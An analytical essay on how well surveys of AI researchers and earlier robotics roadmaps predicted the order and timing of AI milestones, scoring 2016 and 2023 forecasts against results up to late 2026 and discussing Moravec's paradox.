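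| | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

The North American group expected automating retail sales to take twice as long as the Asian group did, and the regional estimates for automating AI researchers' jobs differ by more than forty years. Yet the European and North American groups put all four jobs in the same order, and the Asian group differed only in putting retail sales 0.2 years ahead of truck driving. The Asian group also expected all occupations to be automated five years before AI researchers, which is impossible because AI research is one of those occupations.

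The four jobs also came out in the same order whether respondents were asked for years or for probabilities. In 2016, those asked for years gave an even chance of automation within 10 years for truck drivers, 13.5 for retail workers, 30 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers. Those asked for probabilities put the chance of automation within 20 years at 75% for truck drivers, 60% for retail workers, 20% for surgeons and 1% for AI researchers.

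We would expect respondents to agree about order but not dates if they disagreed mostly about the overall pace of progress, because an error in pace affects every job and cancels when we compare two of them. But four jobs make only six pairs, and most of these are easy to order. Respondents in every region put surgeons at least twice as many years away as retail salespeople. Only truck driving and retail have close dates, and the regions disagree about which comes first. By 2023 the combined forecast put retail slightly earlier.

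### Tasks: a much looser agreement

The order is less stable for narrow tasks. In 2016, some respondents gave years and others gave probabilities. The rank correlation between the two groups' orders is about 0.55, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Those who gave years expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 7 years and produce a fake Taylor Swift song in 10. Those who gave probabilities reversed the order, giving the song a 60% chance within ten years and the essay 25%.

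Much of the trouble comes from round numbers. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer was exactly ten years, so these answers don't rank the 15 tasks. The other half of the respondents estimated the chance that each of these tasks would be achieved within ten years, and their answers ranged from 20% for working out the physical laws of a virtual world to 65% for transcribing speech.

The rank correlation between the 2016 and 2023 surveys is about 0.64 across 31 of the tasks that both included.

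| Task | Place in 2016 | Place in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs | Joint 10th | 1st |
| Write a good high school history essay | 16th | 2nd |
| Fake a song by a particular artist | 21st | 10th |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 5th | 20th |
| Fold laundry | 3rd | 21st |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 12th | 26th |

Writing, programming and music moved up the order, and work with physical objects moved down. The hardest mathematics stayed where it was, with publishable theorems last both times. Bestselling novels rose from 29th to 23rd. The 2019 survey had already moved their date from 2059 to 2034, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. The original paper on the 2016 survey gives 2049 rather than 2059, probably because the 2019 team used a different formula to combine people's answers.

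The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only 14 months apart. Over that time, the forecast dates for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier and 11 moved later. The average shift was one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years. The combined forecast in 2023 put all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years, so a two-year shift can move a task past many others in the order.

### Agreement is not accuracy

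Agreement among the researchers doesn't show that the order is right. They read the same papers and work with the same methods, so they can easily share the same mistake, and surveying more of them won't remove it. In 1964, RAND's experts wrongly agreed that automated translators would come soon.

The respondents' profession may also have affected the order. They put AI researchers last of the four jobs in every region. In 2023, when asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics. They may know best how hard that work is, or people may tend to see the difficulties of their own jobs more clearly than those of other people's.

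### Levermore's test

To check the order, we need to know the outcomes. In February 2023, six and a half years after the 2016 survey, Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts for all 32 tasks. He used the answers of the people who had given years. Because "feasible" meant that a laboratory could do the task within a year, he took a public demonstration by February 2023 as a sign that the task had been feasible five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI could do ten of the 32 tasks and estimated that the forecasts implied about nine.

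Levermore then needed a probability for each task at 5.5 years. He rounded down to the nearest of the three probabilities in the survey, with a minimum of 10%. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that AI could win the World Series of Poker within 5.5 years, so he used 90%. For simple Python programs, the chance was 10% after 3 years and 50% after 10, so he used 10%. The resulting Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

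He also scored altered versions of the forecasts. Multiplying the time until each forecast date by 1.5 changes the pace but keeps the order. Shuffling the dates among the tasks destroys the order, but the overall pace stays the same because the same 32 dates remain. In the model described earlier, the first change adds a shared pace error and the second adds item errors. A forecaster who knew the order but not the pace would score better after the times were multiplied by the right number. One who knew the pace but not the order would, on average, score no worse after a shuffle.

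The last column below applies Levermore's rounding rule to his published table.

| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Levermore's Brier score | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers made them | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 (0.27 in his main text) | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31, from one shuffle | 0.27, the average over all shuffles |
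| The same 28% chance for every task | – | 0.22 |

Shifting the dates in either direction made the score worse, so the researchers had the overall pace about right over this period. Levermore found the same with a smaller factor of 1.2, which gave scores of 0.25 for later dates and 0.24 for sooner ones. Shuffling the dates also made the score worse, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas of AI would progress fastest.

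The evidence about order is weaker than Levermore's figures suggest. His one random shuffle scored 0.31, and only about one shuffle in six scores that badly or worse. About one in nine scores as well as the real forecasts or better, so the researchers' advantage over a random order could be luck. Somebody who expected nine of the 32 tasks to arrive, but had no idea which, would have scored almost as well as the researchers (last row of the table). This is partly because the rounding rule treats a task with perhaps a 30% chance as though it had 10%, which Levermore says is unfair to the forecasters.

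Whether AI could do a task is also partly a matter of judgment. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks that AI could do was 7 to 15. In his first version, the Brier score was 0.19. He then changed StarCraft II from done to not done, and explaining a program's moves in a game from not done to done, which raised the score to 0.21. The whole increase came from the second task, because StarCraft II had a probability of 50% and scores the same either way. He also decided, three months after ChatGPT came out, that AI could not yet write a high school essay that would get high marks. Counting the essay as done raises the score to 0.24.

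Some of these judgments are even harder because a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. The researchers thought Angry Birds would be the easiest task. Levermore marked it as not done because no program had publicly beaten the best players, but probably no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

The test also mostly covers the early end of the list, because only eight of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being achieved within five and a half years. Models have since achieved many more of the tasks.

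### The order behind the score

Concordance measures the order directly and doesn't depend on the rounding rule. Levermore judged only whether each task had arrived, so a pair can be compared only if one task was finished and the other wasn't. With ten finished tasks and 22 others, there are 220 such pairs. The researchers ordered 105 of them correctly and 57 incorrectly. The other 58 were ties, mostly between tasks that both had a forecast of ten years. Counting each tie as half a point, the concordance is 0.61. Treating the essay as done would raise it to 0.63 but worsen the Brier score.

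Nearly all the wrong pairs come from two groups of tasks. AI had done six tasks that the researchers expected only after ten years:

- answering open-ended questions
- answering questions with no settled answer
- writing Python
- transcribing speech
- explaining game moves
- making a video of a scene from a new angle

AI had not done nine tasks that the researchers expected sooner. Four of these were games, and the others included laundry, phone banking and translation. According to Levermore, AI had progressed faster than expected at generating text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. This looks like a field error, and the 2023 respondents partly corrected it by moving Python and essays to the top of the list and laundry and LEGO towards the bottom.

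The respondents who gave probabilities in 2016 ordered the tasks better than the other half did. Ranking the tasks by their median chance of arriving within ten years gives a concordance of 0.72 with Levermore's verdicts, and only 23 of the 220 pairs are ties. Ten finished tasks are too few to show that asking for probabilities is generally better, but it did separate tasks that the other half had placed together at ten years.

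## The 2016 and 2023 milestones checked against what had happened by December 2026

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts when few were due. By 5 December 2026, ten and a half years after the survey, nine of the 14 milestones below were past their median dates. The forecasts here are the ones Grace and colleagues published, which combine the answers of people who gave years with those of people who gave probabilities. All waits run from 1 June 2016, about the middle of the survey period.

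| Group | Milestone | Forecast wait (years) | Reached | Actual wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Angry Birds | 3.0 | Not reached | – |
| Games | World Series of Poker | 3.6 | July 2019 | 3.1 |
| Physical | Folding laundry | 5.6 | Not reached | – |
| Games | StarCraft II | 6.0 | Not reached | – |
| Language | Transcribing speech | 7.8 | September 2022 | 6.3 |
| Language | Translation | 8.0 | March 2023 | 6.8 |
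| Physical | Assembling any LEGO set | 8.4 | Not reached | – |
| Games | All Atari games | 8.8 | March 2020 | 3.8 |
| Language | High school essay | 9.6 | March 2023 | 6.8 |
| Language | Top 40 song | 11.4 | Not reached | – |
| Physical | 5 km race on two legs | 11.8 | April 2026 | 9.9 |
| Language | Bestselling book | 33.0 | Not reached | – |
| Mathematics | Putnam contest | 33.8 | November 2025 | 9.5 |
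| Mathematics | Publishable research | 43.4 | September 2026 | 10.3 |

Each date marks a public result that plausibly meets the survey's wording. The survey asked when tasks would become feasible, so the true dates are probably somewhat earlier. The song is in the language group because no other group fits it better.

### Games

The survey asked for play good enough to win the World Series of Poker. In July 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), two of them, including Chris Ferguson, who has won six World Series events, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The World Series also includes other forms of poker, and Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, did not know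 whether those would be harder for a program that had mastered hold'em. But poker tournaments involve so much luck that winning the World Series isn't a very high bar, so it seems fair to count the milestone as reached.

Grace was mainly writing about Atari. DeepMind had just announced that its program Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in a research benchmark. The survey had asked for *all* Atari games, and there are hundreds. But researchers had chosen 50 of the 57 more or less at random from a larger list, so Grace thought a program that could play these could probably play the rest. A judge could also object that the human baseline was low. It came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, and Grace easily found higher scores online for some games. She still thought it more likely than not that the task was feasible.

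StarCraft II, a real-time war game, is the hardest of the four to judge. The survey's milestone was a program that wins at least half its games against the best players while seeing only a video of the screen. In October 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server, but it received its information from the game's software instead of from video, and the very best players could still beat it. DeepMind then moved on to other projects. Nobody has strictly met the milestone, but DeepMind might well have done so with another year's work, and that would be enough to count as feasible under the survey's definition.

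Researchers thought Angry Birds, a game of knocking down towers with a catapult, would be the easiest of the 32 tasks. Programs have competed in an annual contest since 2012, but Wolter, Haase and Kirsch report in *AI Birds* (2023) that they had not come close to average human players. A program in the contest sees only screenshots and typically has 20 minutes to solve eight new levels in the final. Practice is slow because the game runs in real time even outside the contest. The best program based on machine learning had trained on about 115,000 situations and solved three of eight levels in a 2017 quarter-final.

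General-purpose models did a little better. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on 34 levels. The best model cleared 41% of the levels, compared with 18% for random shots and 65% for a human player. Nobody had trained these models to play the game, and the test is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But no public result shows a program beating the best human players at new levels.

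### Language

Levermore judged that AI could transcribe speech as well as a typical person by February 2023. The date in the table is when OpenAI released Whisper, which transcribed accented and noisy speech well. In October 2016, months after the survey, Microsoft had reported matching professional transcribers, but on recorded telephone conversations, a much narrower test.

The translation and essay milestones are both dated to the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, a month after Levermore judged them unmet. GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. The survey also required the essay to get past plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied text. A judge who includes newer software that looks for machine-written text could disagree that the essay milestone was met. The translation milestone required only the standard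 of a bilingual amateur. By 2025 the best system matched or beat professionals in most language pairs of the annual translation test, so systems must have reached the amateur standard earlier, though 2023 is a guess.

In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song credited to an act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads. But a few thousand sales are enough to top that chart, and the Top 40 is much harder to enter. No novel that its publisher admits is AI-written seems to have made the New York Times list either. Both questions are about whether the work would be *good enough*, so a generous judge could say that AI has reached both milestones and that only the public's reluctance keeps its work off the two lists.

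### Physical tasks

On 19 April 2026 a two-legged robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than any human ever had. The robot was made by the Chinese phone company Honor and finished in 50:26, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon the month before. In the first such race, a year earlier, the winning robot took 2:40:42.

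The survey's milestone was a 5 km race through city streets, whereas the robots ran a half-marathon. At its average pace, the winning robot would cover 5 km in 11:57, which is 52 seconds faster than the human road record of 12:49, set in 2021. The winner navigated by itself. Another Honor robot, with a remote operator, crossed the line first, in 48:19, but lost under the event's scoring rules. Either run would count because the survey required only a two-legged robot body. One robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier.

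Robots have been folding clothes in demonstrations since 2024, but none seems to have matched the speed of an ordinary shop employee. Robots have also built simple models from toy bricks, a much easier task than assembling any set from its printed instructions. Even if a robot has recently done one of these tasks with little publicity, the order would hardly change, because the other milestones had already happened.

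### Mathematics

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for university students in North America. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, so a judge might instead date the milestone to December 2025, when a program from the company Axiom Math solved all 12 problems on the new exam, some of them after the contest's time limit. The order of the milestones is the same with either date.

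The research milestone requires a system to "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems that top journals would publish. Between September and November 2026, AI found proofs of two of the most famous open problems in mathematics (described below), which any journal would publish. But people had posed both problems long before, so a strict judge could say that AI has met only part of the milestone.

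### How far out the dates were

All eight milestones that have arrived came sooner than forecast. The average error was 8.8 years, or a factor of 1.8. Most of that error comes from mathematics, where the Putnam forecast was 24 years too late and the research forecast 33 years too late. The other six forecasts were off by about two years on average, a factor of 1.4, which is good for forecasts made in 2016. The race came two years sooner than forecast, and poker half a year sooner.

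Four of the six unmet milestones are overdue, by 7.5 years for Angry Birds, 4.9 for laundry, 4.5 for StarCraft and 2.1 for LEGO. The song is due in late 2027 and the book in 2049, so we can't score those dates yet. If we include the four overdue milestones and count their delays so far as their errors, the average error over 12 milestones is at least 7.4 years.

Multiplying every forecast by the same factor would not help much, because the mathematics forecasts must be divided by about four and the laundry forecast multiplied by at least 1.9. The errors specific to each field are much larger here than any error in pace that the fields share.

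A forecaster who answered "ten years" to every question would have been wrong by an average of only three years on the eight milestones that arrived. The error is small partly because any milestone that had arrived by December 2026 took less than ten and a half years. Still, the researchers gained little accuracy on these milestones by giving different dates.

### The order

The 14 milestones make 91 pairs. In 15 of them neither milestone has arrived, and one pair is a tie because GPT-4 reached both the translation and essay milestones. The researchers put 40 of the remaining 75 pairs in the right order, a concordance of 0.53, which is about what guessing would give.

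Most of the comparable pairs, 48 of them, match a milestone that has arrived with one that hasn't:

| Not reached | Arrived first, as forecast | Arrived first, against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | None | All eight |
| Laundry | Poker | The other seven |
| StarCraft | Poker | The other seven |
| LEGO | Poker, transcription, translation | Atari, essay, race, Putnam, research |
| Top 40 song | Poker, transcription, translation, Atari, essay | Race, Putnam, research |
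| Bestselling book | Poker, transcription, translation, Atari, essay, race | Putnam, research |

That is 16 right and 32 wrong. The researchers did better on pairs in which both milestones have been reached, getting 24 of 27 right. Their three mistakes were putting Atari after both transcription and translation, and the Putnam after the race.

The next table splits the 75 pairs by group. Each cell shows how many comparable pairs the researchers had in the right order.

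| | Games | Language | Physical | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Games** | 2 of 5 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| **Language** | | 8 of 8 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 10 |
| **Physical** | | | 0 of 2 | 1 of 6 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | 1 of 1 |

The researchers ordered 11 of 16 pairs correctly within groups, a concordance of 0.69, and 29 of 59 between groups, or 0.49. This fits the idea that forecasters get the order right within a field but not between fields, but the support comes almost entirely from language. In games and physical tasks, the researchers got within-group pairs wrong more often than right. Six of the eight language pairs also involve the song or the book, which were fairly easy to put last.

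The forecast order was least accurate when physical tasks were paired with mathematical ones. Researchers expected robots to fold laundry and assemble LEGO about 25 to 38 years before AI could match the best Putnam contestants or do publishable mathematical research. The mathematical milestone came first in all four pairs.

The score depends heavily on when we calculate it. In June 2025, before AI had reached either mathematics milestone, the researchers had ordered 37 of 54 comparable pairs correctly, a concordance of 0.69. Their order looked good because none of the milestones they had ranked last had happened yet. The concordance had fallen to 0.61 by the end of 2025, after the Putnam result, and the two milestones reached in 2026 lowered it to 0.53.

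The 18 milestones not in the table are mostly language and image tasks. Levermore judged that AI had done at least five of them by February 2023, within 6.7 years, including writing simple Python programs. The forecasts for these five ran from 8.2 to 11.6 years, so they all arrived earlier than forecast, as transcription and translation did, and they all came before laundry.

### If a judge disagrees

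The judgments on StarCraft and mathematical research are the most doubtful in the table. If AlphaStar's result counts, AI reached the StarCraft milestone in October 2019, after 3.4 years. If a research system has to choose its own theorems, AI hasn't reached the mathematical research milestone.

| Judgment | Pairs in the right order | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 40 of 75 | 0.53 |
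| StarCraft reached in 2019 | 50 of 80 | 0.63 |
| Mathematical research not reached | 40 of 69 | 0.58 |
| Both changes | 50 of 75 | 0.67 |

Both changes improve the researchers' results. Without the research milestone, the average date error on the milestones that have arrived falls from 8.8 years to 5.3. Other reversals worsen the results. If a judge decides that Pluribus could not win the World Series because it plays only one kind of poker, and changes no other judgment, the concordance drops to 0.41. Poker had one of the earliest forecast dates and was the first milestone to arrive, so it appears in a dozen correct pairs. Reversing the judgment on the song changes hardly anything.

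A fair judge could therefore put the concordance between roughly 0.4 and 0.7. There are too few milestones, and the pairs are too closely connected, to tell whether the researchers as a group ordered the milestones better than chance.

### The 2023 survey and the proofs of 2026

In October 2023 the researchers had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues list the six tasks, out of 39, that the respondents expected to take more than ten years:

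| Task | Forecast wait (years) | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 | Unclear |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 12 | Unclear |
| Wire a new house | 17 | Not reached |
| Research and write a good machine learning paper | 19 | Disputed |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 22 | Reached, on a generous reading |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 27 | Reached, September 2026 |

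The survey's example of a long-standing problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. One of the seven asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, always have smooth solutions. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an answer. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force.

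In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

The Navier–Stokes proof arrived 2.9 years after the survey, about a ninth of the time researchers had forecast. That is a large error in the date, but the error in the order is worse. They put the proof last of the 39 tasks, so they wrongly placed it after every task on the list that AI has not yet done. These include wiring a house, which they expected ten years before the proof, and folding laundry and assembling LEGO, which they expected within ten years of the survey. These errors in order will remain even if robots later do the tasks.

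The researchers surveyed in 2023 brought many forecasts forward after a year of dramatic results in language. Among those asked to give years, the average forecast for a bestselling book, excluding extreme answers, moved about six years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the forecast for publishable theorems did not move. The progress in language should have warned them that mathematics could soon follow, but they seem to have treated it as a separate problem, and the same general models were soon doing both language and mathematics.

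In mathematics, as in Go, a program can make millions of attempts and learn which ones worked. Software such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but no such checker exists for laundry or house wiring. A forecaster who ranked tasks by how easily a program could check its own answers would have put theorems well ahead of wiring.

The survey's most popular answer about which jobs machines would take over last was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. The proofs also give some reason to doubt that choice, but they do not refute it, because mathematicians do more than prove theorems. They choose problems, teach, and judge other people's work. Machines have not fully taken over any of the jobs in the survey, so nobody can yet check whether the survey got their order right.

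### In defence of the forecasters

The forecasts were about what was feasible, but laboratories put very unequal effort into feasible tasks. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem, while Angry Birds had a yearly contest with small university teams. When Grace wrote about the game in 2020, a commenter, Niel Bowerman, wondered whether any major laboratory had tried it with enough computing power. The milestone may have been feasible for years. Leaving out Angry Birds raises the 2016 concordance from 0.53 to 0.60, and adding the two changes to StarCraft and mathematical research raises it to 0.75. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for laundry, because several well-funded companies have tried hard to build robots that fold it.

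The wording of the mathematics tasks is also open to dispute. The 2023 version required AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans". Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which relied heavily on AI, of blowup with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). If people supplied the main idea in September, AI had more help than the survey allowed. But human mathematicians also build on each other's ideas, and this objection could move the date only slightly, not enough to put house wiring first.

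The 2016 forecasts also rest on small groups. Only 31 people gave a date for mathematical research, and few of them compared it directly with laundry. If the survey had asked them to rank the two, some might have noticed that mathematical research, unlike laundry, doesn't require handling physical objects.

Finally, a median leaves half the probability on earlier dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Such machines could presumably solve famous mathematical problems too, so the researchers as a group gave roughly a 10% chance, at least, to what happened in September 2026, and events with a 10% chance are not rare. This is a good defence of the date but a weaker one of the order, because in the future they had in mind, machines that could solve a Millennium problem by 2027 could also do other tasks such as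 wiring a house.

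## Robots, and whether what is hard for people is hard for machines

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry almost 38 years before it produced publishable mathematical research, but the research came first. They probably ranked the tasks partly by how hard people find them, since most adults can fold a shirt but very few can prove a new theorem. Robots are a good test of whether tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, because people find most housework easy and engineers have been trying to automate it for decades.

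### Early forecasts of household robots

In 1964 RAND's automation panel expected robots to be widely used around 1990 for jobs such as housework and refuse collection. It expected a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test slightly later. Language models now arguably score that high or come close, while the only common household robots are vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers.

In *The Universal Robot*, Hans Moravec (1991), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the best robots of the time with the simpler invertebrates. He thought that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like senses and movement possible, and that such robots could do for physical work what personal computers did for data. Computers became far faster, but the first popular household robot, the Roomba of 2002, only vacuumed floors. In *When will computer hardware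 match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines with enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes his expectation that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, a forecast that can't be judged until 2038.

### The US robotics roadmaps

American roboticists later made forecasts together in four workshops in the summer of 2008, where more than 140 people from companies, national laboratories and universities worked out what robots could do and what research they needed (Christensen 2009, *A National Roadmap for Robotics*). According to the Computing Research Association's *U.S. Lags Globally in Robotics Development* (2009), robots could become as prevalent as computers in daily American life within the next decade, which did not happen. The roadmap's next edition, *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), contains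 almost the same forecast, but with "the next decades" in place of a single decade.

The 2013 edition set goals for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead and described some of them as possible "with sustained research and development". The first roadmap had urged Congress to spend more on robotics, so the goals are partly an argument for funding and shouldn't count as median forecasts.

| | By 2018 | By 2023 | By 2028 |
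|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Any modern town with clearly lit and marked roads, about as safely as a person | Any city, and unpaved roads | Anywhere a person can drive |
| Hands | Simple hands grip objects reliably | Hands with ten or more joints do some fine handling | Hands with nearly human touch handle the objects found in factories |
| Fetching and carrying | Laboratory robots pick up and place simple objects | Robots climb stairs and recover from some failures | Fast work in completely unfamiliar places |

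The later goals in each row of the roadmap mostly include the earlier ones, so getting them in the right order takes no skill. All the goals in a column have the same date, so they don't show whether driving or the use of hands was expected to come first. The roadmap gives very little information about order, although it covers exactly the tasks whose order we would like to know.

The dates for driving were too early. Driverless taxis opened to the public only in 2020, and no vehicle can yet drive in any city and on unpaved roads, which was the goal for 2023. But in 2016 the roadmap's editor, Henrik Christensen, and his colleagues thought they had been too cautious. According to UC San Diego's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016), progress in self-driving cars had "far outpaced" the 2013 predictions, while the best robots could grasp objects about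 as well as a one-year-old child. Xconomy's *New U.S. "Roadmap" Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016) reports that the new edition's forecast was for cars to drive in any city within the next decade. This moved the date from 2023 to 2026, despite the reported progress. Christensen also predicted that children born in 2016 would never have to learn to drive.

The forecasters' biggest omission was the kind of robot that succeeded first. In 2009 they concentrated on robots that could work in messy, unfamiliar places. By 2013 the largest change, which they say they had not contemplated, was fleets of 1,000 to 10,000 robots in a single building, carrying out 10,000 to 100,000 tasks an hour. These robots worked in warehouses and hospital corridors, with maps of the floor and some advance knowledge of each job. Companies had made the job easier for robots by changing the building,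 which a ranking based on the difficulty of the original job doesn't take into account.

### What robots do in 2026

*Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Amazon now has more than a million robots and about 1.5 million workers. 虎嗅's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that most of the robots move things around and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up an item or a parcel. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, whose robots slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. A later model can lift 567 kg, but the worker still has to reach in and take out the item.

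Amazon's Vulcan arm, which does reach into shelves, succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) between January and March 2025. But the software couldn't plan an attempt for about 19.4% of requests and passed them to a person. If both figures cover the same work, the robot completed about 73% of requests. Each failure also means moving the shelves again, so even a 90% success rate can be a nuisance.

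Progress with warehouse robots is uneven. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025, but no longer uses it, according to a note added the following February to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*. Popa (2026), *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*, reports that robots have begun sorting returned clothes in Germany and Poland, a task their maker's chief executive calls the hardest handling problem in fashion logistics. At Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots move goods and sort parcels, and staff do more monitoring, maintenance and fault-finding, according to Stenlund (2026), *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*.

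Household robots are further behind. 1X offers a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month (Mielnik 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). Its hands have touch sensors and can control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. In October 2026 an operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The buyer is therefore paying for a person to do the housework remotely, which is not what the RAND panel meant by a household robot.

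Robots could carry half a tonne of shelving years before they could reliably take a bottle off a shelf, although most people would find taking the bottle much easier.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec had described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old child. People now call this Moravec's paradox, and usually state it more generally as the claim that what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

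His explanation was evolutionary. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement encode a billion years of experience of the world. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because the older, unconscious knowledge supports it. People are so good at seeing and moving that both seem easy, but they still find reasoning hard because they are bad at it. On this view, how hard people find a task mostly reflects how long the ability to do it has been evolving.

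As a forecast, this implies that machines should get the newest human skills first, but it gives no dates. However, Moravec expected robots to develop roughly as animals did, from invertebrate to reptile and eventually to human, which puts reasoning last. These two orders are consistent only if a computer can do isolated pieces of reasoning, such as checkers, long before any machine has a person's general intelligence.

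### Does the paradox predict anything?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox, which holds that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and look for a negative correlation. Instead, he says, researchers think of the tasks that interest them. Nobody discusses tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ.

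An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. If researchers notice all the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only a tenth of the rest, the correlation among the tasks they notice is −0.82.

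Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in small closed worlds, such as a set of blocks to stack, and failed elsewhere because they lacked common sense. If reasoning depends on common sense, it may not be a separate and easy skill. Computer vision, once a standard example of something hard for machines, improved suddenly around 2012 with deep learning, whose main ideas already existed when Moravec wrote. Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox gives people false comfort about robots, because robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

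I think he is right about the selection of examples, but the 2016 survey partly avoids this problem because its organisers chose the tasks before anyone knew the outcomes. Pairing its two mathematical milestones with its three physical ones gives six pairs, and the researchers ordered one of them correctly. Anyone applying Moravec's paradox, which was already well known in 2016, would have put both mathematical milestones first and got five right. The only miss would have been the pair in which the robot race came five months before the research milestone. Six pairs that depend mostly on one jump in mathematics are a weak test, though, and the organisers were also choosing tasks that interested them.

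Narayanan's view of reasoning has fared less well. He called superhuman AI reasoning a myth and described scientific research as very much unsolved, some months before AI proved famous open conjectures. But he also suggested that machines may be limited by a lack of *verifiers*, meaning quick, accurate ways to tell whether an answer is right. Nobody can check millions of legal arguments the way a program can check millions of chess games. The proofs fit that suggestion well, because a proof can be checked.

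### Rankings of jobs

Economists have ranked jobs by how hard they would be for machines, with mixed success. Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, argued that computers are good at work that people can describe in rules. They gave driving as an example of work that people can't describe this way, because a driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in too many things at once. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with a person on board. Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write the rules, but a program that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write them. Their judgment applied to only one method, as did the 1990 ranking of games. Still, it was good advice for at least twenty years for people deciding in 2004 whether to become truck drivers.

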